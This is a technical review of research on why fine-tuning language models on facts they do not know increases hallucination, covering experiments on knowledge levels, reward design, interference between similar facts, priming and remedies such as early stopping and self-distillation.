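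An example with invented numbers shows how the training loss pushes a model to guess. A model is trained on the correct answers to 100 birthplace questions, 60 of which it already knows. It can lower its loss on those 60 by recalling the town, but it has nothing to recall for the other 40. Suppose that on each of these 40 it starts by putting 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreading the rest evenly over 1,000 towns. The correct town then has a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of $-\ln 0.0001 \approx 9.2$. If the model stops saying "I don't know" and spreads all its probability evenly over the towns, the loss falls to 6.9. If it also uses the sound of the person's name to narrow the choice to 50 towns, including the right one, the loss falls to 3.9.

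The model has not learned any birthplaces, but each step towards a plausible guess has lowered its loss. On 100 new questions, of which it again knows 60, it would name a town every time. It would get the 60 right, and perhaps one more by luck, and give about 39 false answers in the same tone as the true ones.

The model could also memorise the 40 towns. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers this harmless but not very useful, since developers want a model that can answer new questions. Goldberg argues that the harm comes when the model generalises from these examples, because it then learns to make up answers.

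Imitation can also teach a model to withhold what it knows, if the writer declines to answer questions that the model could have answered. Goldberg warns that copying ChatGPT's answers could teach a smaller model both to withhold answers and to make them up, since it knows a different set of facts than ChatGPT. Schulman likewise predicted that models trained this way would hallucinate more. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models lost accuracy on factual questions, though a mismatch in answer format may explain the loss.

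Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a person or a program scores them. This conclusion depends on the premise that developers cannot tell which facts a model knows. If they can find out by testing the model, they can change the target answers for facts it does not know and keep using supervised training.

One commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had reported less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. This result does not contradict Goldberg's argument, which covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, because OpenAI measured hallucination on tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts. The result shows that supervised fine-tuning can reduce one kind of hallucination even if it increases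 another.

### Sorting facts into four levels of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know affects it. They used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and short questions built from Wikipedia facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

Before fine-tuning, they measured what the model knew by asking each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen demonstrations. For every prompt, they took the model's most probable answer, known as the greedy answer, and sampled 16 more with some randomness. They used the resulting 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers to assign each question one of four levels of knowledge.

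| Level | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all correct | not needed |
| Maybe known | some correct, some wrong | not needed |
| Weakly known | none correct | at least one correct |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct |

Using many prompts matters because a model can fail on a fact under one set of demonstrations and recall it under another. The line between weak knowledge and "unknown" is the least certain. A single correct answer out of 160 counts as weak knowledge, and a model could produce one by chance on a question with few plausible answers, such as what language someone speaks. The "unknown" label still seems sound, because none of the fine-tuned models compared below answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

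### Slow learning, then a fall in accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of unknown ones from none to all. They evaluated each model when it did best on a separate set of questions, and again after it had learned every training example.

The models learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked after the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones, then declined as it learned the rest. A higher share of unknown examples lowered accuracy regardless of training length, but the drop was much larger after long training.

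To separate the effects of the two kinds of example, the researchers fitted a linear formula to measurements taken throughout training:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}} \frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}} \frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known examples (those in the top three levels) and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The estimates were $\beta_0 = 36.9$, $\beta_{\text{kn}} = 7.3$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}} = -8.3$, and the formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it.

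The formula also shows why accuracy first rises and then falls. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.10 = 39.4\%$ when the model has learned 90% of the known half and 20% of the unknown half. It falls to $36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4\%$ when the model has learned everything.

Models learn unknown examples late, so the second coefficient in this analysis could include damage from long training in general. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with newer open models and included a version trained only on highly known facts. Long training alone did little harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which ended with 95.8% accuracy on highly known facts outside the training data when trained only on highly known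 facts, compared with 78.0% when trained on an equal mix of known and unknown facts.

Training on unknown facts also hurt performance on seven types of question missing from the training data. For these questions, Gekhman and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown examples and 3.2 for known ones. Training a model on unknown facts about where places are can thus make it slightly worse at naming company founders.

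### Early stopping and the value of partly known facts

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model learns the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues showed how much this matters by training each model on the same number of examples, all from a single level. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly with early stopping and after learning all its examples.

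| Training examples | All questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Even a model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly with early stopping, but only 55.8% after full training. The original model had answered all of these questions correctly under all 10 prompts. Training on weakly known examples also did considerable damage, so the danger is not limited to facts that a model has never produced.

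Deleting the unknown examples has a similar effect. With early stopping, deletion made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the unknown examples had neither helped nor harmed the model up to that point. After full training, models trained without them were much more accurate. Deletion is therefore safer for a developer who cannot easily tell when to stop, but it requires testing the model on every example. Early stopping requires only a set of questions to track accuracy. Those questions must include facts the model already knows, because accuracy on the new material will keep rising while accuracy on the old facts falls.

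The timing of known examples may also matter. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes KnownPatch, a method that reduces hallucination by adding a small number of known examples late in training.

Training on maybe-known examples gave the best overall accuracy of any single level, 43.6%, which was 3.1 points higher than training on highly known ones. Almost the whole gain came from questions the model only partly knew. A likely reason is that highly known facts give a model no practice with facts it recalls unreliably. A developer who kept only the facts a model never gets wrong would therefore discard the most useful examples. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in prompts, where half-known demonstrations scored slightly higher than fully known ones.

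### What a model answers when it does not know

Gekhman and colleagues looked mainly at facts that the model knew already. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model does with questions it cannot answer. They proposed that it falls back on a "blind guess" learned from the training examples it could not answer either. If $s_i$ is the target of training example $i$, the best blind guess is the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

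$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess, which ignores the question completely, gives each answer a probability equal to how often it occurs among the examples the model does not know. If 8 of the 40 unknown birthplace questions have the answer "London", the guess gives London a probability of 20%. This is an idealisation, since a person's name usually gives some clue to where they were born.

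Kang and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B on two versions of data from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, only the familiar questions had this even spread, while the correct answer to the unfamiliar ones was B half the time and C half the time. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards an even split between B and C. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

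However, the experiment defined "unfamiliar" broadly. A question counted as unfamiliar if the negative log-probability of its correct letter was above 0.36, so the base model could still give that letter a probability of nearly 70%. The experiment shows what happens as a model becomes less sure, but many of its "unfamiliar" examples were probably not unknown to the model.

A second experiment changed the targets themselves. The researchers drew 12 answers to each TriviaQA question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models:

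- The first learned the true answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the true answer for the rest. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly declined.
- The third learned "I don't know" equally often, but for questions chosen at random. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

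The third model is a control. If the second model had learned only that "I don't know" is a common answer, the two would have behaved alike. They did not, so the second model had evidently learned to connect that response with some internal sign that it did not know the answer. This supports the central idea of the behaviour-cloning argument, that training examples beyond a model's knowledge teach it what to do when it does not know.

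Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling unknown examples with "I don't know", an early form of refusal training. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the number of correct answers per 100 questions fell from 43 to about 36. Longer training reduced the accuracy of the model trained on the original answers, but not that of the model trained on the relabelled examples.

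### Reinforcement learning can teach guessing too

Schulman and Goldberg both looked to reinforcement learning for a solution. Kang and colleagues showed that it depends on the reward. Both of their reward schemes gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. One scheme also took away 3 for abstaining, while the other gave abstention a score of 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns an average of

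$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

by answering. For a random guess among four options, that is −1.75. Guessing is better than abstaining if abstention costs 3 points, but worse if it costs nothing. In the second scheme, answering pays only when $p$ is above 0.6. The trained models behaved accordingly on unfamiliar questions, with more random guesses under the first scheme and more abstentions under the second.

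For longer answers, developers often use a reward model, a language model trained to predict how good an answer is. Reward models can also hallucinate. When all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, a reward model predicted high rewards for unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. When the unfamiliar training examples were all false, it predicted low rewards for unfamiliar answers.

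Kang and colleagues argued that overestimates do more harm because they lead a model to keep inventing details. To avoid overestimates, they built a "conservative" reward model on Llama 2 7B and trained it on that model's own answers. Where Llama 2 lacks knowledge, its answers tend to be false and get low scores, so the reward model learns to give low scores to unfamiliar material. They also trained a standard reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which has knowledge that Llama 2 lacks. The table shows the average percentage of true facts in biographies and in summaries of book and film plots.

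| Training method | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47 | 45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64 | 80 |

The conservative version produced about as many true facts as the standard one and far fewer false ones, so its score did not rise just because it gave less information. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet programme, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy, while the conservative version described a series of short films featuring puppets.

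The comparison still leaves two doubts. The conservative reward model's training answers came from Llama 2, so they also resembled the answers it later scored, and that resemblance alone could make it more accurate. The researchers also used FActScore both to label the training answers and to measure the results, so a model could score higher by exploiting FActScore's mistakes.

### Teaching a model a new domain

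Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents because the model does not know what they contain. According to the behaviour-cloning argument, such documents are about the worst possible training data. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. They used a form of LoRA that trained about 1% of the model's weights, and went through the data four times.

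On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, GPT-4 judged 44% of the model's answers correct, 38% correct but with extra details, and 18% wrong. The model's answers averaged 86 words, and the reference answers 48. GPT-4 checked the answers only against the references, so the extra details are not necessarily hallucinations.

The researchers then tested the model on the names of 39 functions and parameters from the library. Of these names, 23, such as "add_data", reveal their purpose, but the researchers judged that the other 16, such as "test_cache", do not. For each item, the model had to describe what it does, name it from a description, pick it out from similar names, and compare it with an equivalent in another company's software, moving on to the next task only if it passed the previous one.

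| Type of name | Total | Describe | Name | Pick out | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the purpose | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not reveal it | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model described 87% of the items with revealing names and 19% of the others. It seems to have inferred the purpose from the name, much as the model in the birthplace example guessed a town from the sound of a surname. The third test, in which the model had to choose between the real name and four similar ones, supports this. The model got one of the nine remaining items right, while random choice would have got about two.

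These results show that the model learned little about the library, but they don't show that fine-tuning made it hallucinate more. Porwal and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model before fine-tuning, when it might already have invented the same descriptions. They also did not train a version on facts the model already knew. The dataset was small, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

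However, *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of medical hallucinations, cites several studies in which models fine-tuned for a domain hallucinated less than general-purpose ones. These findings may be compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, in which the most useful training examples were facts that the model partly knew. General-purpose models are usually pre-trained on a good deal of medical text, so medical fine-tuning data may contain many such facts, whereas data about a new software library would contain almost none. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning suits domains covered in pre-training, and new facts are better supplied in the prompt, but neither set of results tests this directly.

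### What the argument predicts and what it misses

If training on answers a model does not know teaches it to guess, then replacing those answers should change how it responds when it does not know an answer, and Kang and colleagues found that it does. Removing them should reduce hallucination, and Becker and colleagues found that it did when they limited the training targets of two recent small models to facts the base models knew.

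Gekhman and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy on facts the model had known, which is harder to explain. A model that switches from "I don't know" to a wrong guess becomes less honest, but its accuracy does not fall, since both responses score zero. The argument explains the fall only if we also assume that a model trained to guess on some questions will start guessing on questions it could have answered from memory.

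The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the model learns a habit of guessing. Such a habit should be quick to learn, because it applies to every unknown example at once, whereas each new fact has to be memorised separately. But the unknown examples did almost no harm early in training, when the model had learned few of them. The harm came as the model memorised them, which Goldberg considered harmless. Accuracy does not measure whether the model had already become more willing to guess on questions outside its knowledge. To test this, researchers could take a model that sometimes says "I don't know", train one copy on true answers it knows and another on true answers it does not, and compare how often each still declines to answer.

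Another commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that Schulman's argument may hold only if fine-tuning leaves the graph of facts unchanged, since a model that adjusts all its weights could store the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts and no longer had to guess at those, but it lost facts it had known before.

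Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the names in the new facts matter. Training on facts about invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, caused models to forget real facts, and they forgot more as the number of new facts grew. But training on a million facts about random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42, caused almost no forgetting. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored in the weights. If training on unknown answers only taught models a habit of answering, both kinds of names should have done equal harm.

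## How learning new facts damages facts already stored

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for these errors, which is a much narrower sense than usual. Their definition covers a model that placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning and places it in Greece afterwards, but not a model that makes up a country for a village missing from its training data, because that model never had the correct answer.

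In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not answer. They then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before training. Accuracy on these held-out questions first rose to 93% as the model adapted to the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on questions they could already answer.

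The model lost more accuracy on facts that it knew less firmly. On questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Leaving out the new facts prevented most of this loss, but it lowered accuracy more on facts that the model could produce only occasionally. Accuracy on those facts fell from about 16% to 5% after training on only well-known facts, and to about 14% after training on the mixture.

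### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the behaviour-cloning argument, the damage comes from a learned habit of guessing. That habit would have to spread to questions the model could have answered from memory. If it does, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts are about.

A second explanation is that a model has limited capacity for storing facts, so new ones push out old ones. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old facts.

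The third process is interference. A model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so a change to one fact also changes similar ones. New facts should therefore mainly damage old facts that resemble them. All three processes could operate at once.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model to learn which country each of a set of invented places is in. The names were either realistic, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42, and nothing else differed. The model learned every new fact, even when there were a million of them. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers, whether there were a thousand facts or a million.

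A shortage of space can't explain this gap, since the model also had to store the facts about identifiers. However, the experiment probably never came close to filling the model. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers amount to less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Capacity could still matter for a model that has to learn far more facts.

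The result is evidence against a general habit of guessing, but a model could still have learned to guess when it sees an unfamiliar name and to treat strings beginning with "Loc_" as a separate task. Changing the answers gave some further evidence. With realistic place names in the questions, the drop was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. With identifiers, it was about 4 points for all three. The damage therefore depended on how the questions named the places and hardly at all on the answers.

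Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's hidden states for the invented places resembled those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

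| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

The damage rises steadily with similarity, as interference predicts. Because the similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, the training cannot have created them.

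### How similar facts get mixed up

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that looks things up by similarity. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$ called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the matrix by the key:

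$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new place $n$ with the answer $a$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_n^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For an old place $h$, this changes the score of each answer by

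$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n, k_h\rangle.$$

The last factor is the overlap between the keys of the new place and those of the old place. If the overlap is zero, learning the new fact does not affect the old fact.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model could come to place Milan in Greece. Suppose the answer vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\eta$ is 1, which is far larger than a real training step. Before learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 20%. The first factor is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ for Greece and $-0.2$ for Italy. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.63 and its score for Italy falls by 0.14. If Italy was ahead by 0.6 before the update, Greece is now ahead by 0.17. With an overlap of only 0.1, as one might expect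 for an identifier, Italy would stay ahead by 0.49.

Over many new facts, these changes add up. The approximate chance of losing an old fact is

$$P(\text{lose } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{n_j}, k_h\rangle^2,$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. More new facts, greater overlap and a smaller lead all make a loss more likely. The smaller lead may be why the model lost more of the facts it only partly knew.

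The experiments support the idea of interference better than they support the formula for measuring it. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to rank conditions, not to predict the size of a drop, but one ranking is wrong if the similarities in the table above are the overlaps in the formula. The average squared overlap for identifiers would then be at least $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, so $S_h$ would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers. It cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 realistic names. The million identifiers should therefore be more harmful, yet the drop was at most 4 points for them and 10.3 points for the realistic names. Perhaps all hidden states have a large part in common, which raises every similarity without linking particular places.

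### New answers that appear in the wrong places

If interference works like this, a model should sometimes give a newly learned answer to other questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found this after teaching models a single short text. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as "vermilion".

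Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, write 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods), and trained a separate copy of the model on each text. The priming score for a keyword $w$ is the average factor by which its probability increased in other contexts $c$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)}\right].$$

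Priming was much weaker in contexts on other themes, which fits the idea that new facts mainly affect similar ones. A high priming score does not always mean a visible error. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its score is 100, but users will still almost never see it.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave a text's keyword before training on that text. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 tended to cause priming, and others caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern appeared after a model had seen a text only three times, once every 20 batches. It was much weaker when the text was placed in the prompt instead of used for training.

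Sun and colleagues say they do not know why surprising texts spread further. One reason may be that the model has to change more to learn them. In PaLM 2, priming did increase together with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Overlap between keys can't fully explain how much a fact spreads, since that also depends on how unexpected the fact is.

Two methods reduced priming. The first rewrites a text so that intermediate statements lead up to the surprising word and make it more predictable. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Because the content stayed much the same, the result is also good evidence that surprise itself causes priming. The second method discards the largest 8% of the weight updates and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, it reduced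 priming by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text. This is surprising because one would expect the largest updates to matter most for learning.

### When one kind of fact is entirely new

Even a few new facts in the training data can do a lot of harm if they are all of one kind. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* by Dang and colleagues tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them. They then used facts about half of these people as the known facts for fine-tuning and wrote the test questions about the other half. The unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies the model had not been taught.

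A baseline model was trained to answer questions about all four kinds of fact, using examples about people it had already learned about. For each of four other models, the examples for one kind of fact were all about people the model had not learned about. The table shows accuracy on facts about the test people, all of whom the models had already learned about.

| Kind of fact that was new | Baseline accuracy on that kind (%) | Accuracy after training on new facts (%) |
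|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Subject of study | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The problem was not limited to small models. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell by about 81% relative to baseline in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B.

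Dang and colleagues then varied the share of new facts within a single kind of fact. When they kept the known examples, accuracy fell slowly at first and sharply only once new facts made up most of the examples. Accuracy dropped a lot even with only a few new facts when they removed the known examples. They conclude that a few facts of an entirely unfamiliar kind do more harm than a larger number mixed with known ones.

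Part of this drop may come from lack of practice, because a model that never sees a known birth year in fine-tuning gets no training in retrieving the birth years it learned from the biographies. Comparing these models with a version trained on no birth-year questions would help separate the effect of missing practice from the harm caused by the new facts. The lower accuracy on real-world questions is better evidence of damage, because none of the models practised on those.

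The damage also spreads through wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on questions that require some reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and again used unknown people for one type of question. They then tested several variations of that question type. The table shows how far accuracy fell compared with a model trained only on known facts.

| Test question compared with the training question | Share of words in common | Drop (%) |
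|---|---|---|
| Identical form | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Same meaning, similar words | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Different meaning, similar words | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Same meaning, different words | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different meaning, different words | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Performance fell far more on a question about whether the birth year is even than on one that asked about odd numbers in different words. Wording mattered more than meaning in this test. But the questions with different meanings were closely related, and many required the same fact, so the test covered only a narrow range of meanings. The test also varied the wording around a name, while Kaplan and colleagues varied the name itself, and both kinds of similarity seem to matter.

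### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but no longer use it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that fine-tuning can suppress facts without erasing them. They studied a simplified transformer with one layer, which answers by combining what it associates with the subject $s$ of a question and what it associates with the type of question $q$:

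$$\text{scores} = \alpha\, W_V\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\, W_V\phi(q).$$

Here $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, $W_V$ holds the stored associations, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject. For a question about someone's occupation, the subject might be associated with "chemist" while the question type is associated with a common occupation such as "actor".

Suppose the subject gives "chemist", the correct answer, a score of 4 and the question type gives "actor" a score of 2, and each score is multiplied by its attention weight. With attention split evenly, "chemist" scores higher, by 2 to 1. If attention on the subject falls to 0.3, "actor" scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2, although $W_V$ has not changed. For a famous chemist whose subject score is 10, "chemist" would still score higher, by 3 to 1.4.

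Ghosal and colleagues proved that training on a weakly stored fact can shift a model's attention from the subject of a question to the question type. This happens if the question type supports the right answer better than the subject does, and it affects every subject in questions of that type. Training on well-known facts moves attention back towards the subject. The shift can occur even when the training facts aren't new. In their simulations, the model had seen all of them in pre-training.

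Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions about countries, sports and occupations. All the training answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but one training set covered popular subjects and the other covered obscure ones. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject of the question. Accuracy without fine-tuning was only 20.1%, so training on obscure subjects still improved overall accuracy, but by less than training on popular ones. These results therefore don't show that the model lost answers it used to give.

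Dang and colleagues similarly found that training on unknown people reduced the attention that the model paid to the person's name when it began to state a fact, and that accuracy fell along with attention. To test whether the drop in attention caused the drop in accuracy, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected kind of fact and on real-world questions. However, attention to the names in the real-world questions fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. The penalty limits changes to the information that the attention layers pass on as well as changes to the attention itself, so it may have worked by reducing interference.

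Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) found evidence against the attention explanation. They trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new ones. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, but the attention patterns hardly changed. A much simpler network with no attention layers, trained to match random keys with answers, showed the same collapse. The researchers conclude that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers (the MLPs), which store many of the associations.

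In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy instead fell as the model learned the new facts. One likely reason for the difference in timing is that half of their training examples were facts the model already knew, while Zucchet and colleagues initially trained only on new people. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed in biographies of the original people, the model recovered some of its performance, but the early drop remained. Fine-tuning on rare people from the original set did not cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on the less common people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

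Kaplan and colleagues' results also suggest that the damage comes mainly from changes to the feed-forward layers. When they trained only those layers, the model learned the new facts and lost as many old ones as under ordinary training. When they trained only the attention layers, it lost almost none. If shifts in attention were the main cause, training the attention layers should have done more harm. However, half of their data was well-known facts, which on Ghosal and colleagues' account would have kept attention on the subject.

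The best evidence that some facts survive comes from KnownPatch, a method in which Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts of all four kinds and then on a small number of known ones. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, the model was almost as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. Training on the same examples in random order worked less well. Even 5% known facts at the end helped.

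The patch did not include the tested facts, so it cannot have retaught them. It also helped with kinds of fact that it did not cover. For example, known examples about universities could help a model recall birth years, which would be very hard to explain if the birth years were gone from the weights. But the model had learned only about half of the unknown facts by that point, and longer training might have erased more of the old ones. The reported tests also cover only old facts, so they don't show how many of the new ones the model kept.

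Both kinds of damage therefore seem to occur. A model can attend too little to the subject of a question, which a few known examples can correct, and it can overwrite associations in its feed-forward layers. How much of each occurs probably depends on the training data and the length of training.

### Protecting old facts during training

Developers can limit the damage with self-distillation, which trains a model on new facts while keeping its answers close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass through the known facts, so that it learned the question format. They then froze a copy as the "teacher" and continued training on the mixture of known and unknown facts with the loss

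$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second penalises the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities on the same training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The method does not require the original pre-training data.

With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The table compares self-distillation with other methods, several of which restrict the weights directly: weight decay keeps them small, a distance penalty keeps them close to an earlier copy, and elastic weight consolidation limits changes to those that seem most important for known facts.

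| Method | Held-out facts correct (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Distance penalty | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only feed-forward layers | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Training only attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

None of the methods that restrict the weights works nearly as well as self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues argue that these methods limit all changes alike, whereas self-distillation limits the changes in answer scores through which interference causes damage. To support this, they applied the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. The loss in one experiment was about 3 points with this version, compared with about 10 with ordinary training. Applying the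 penalty to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

The hidden states of real places also shifted during training, by about 5% in all the models as they learned the question format. The shift grew to about 11% under ordinary training on realistic invented names, but stayed near 5% with self-distillation or when random identifiers replaced the names. Self-distillation thus seems to prevent the extra movement that similar names cause.

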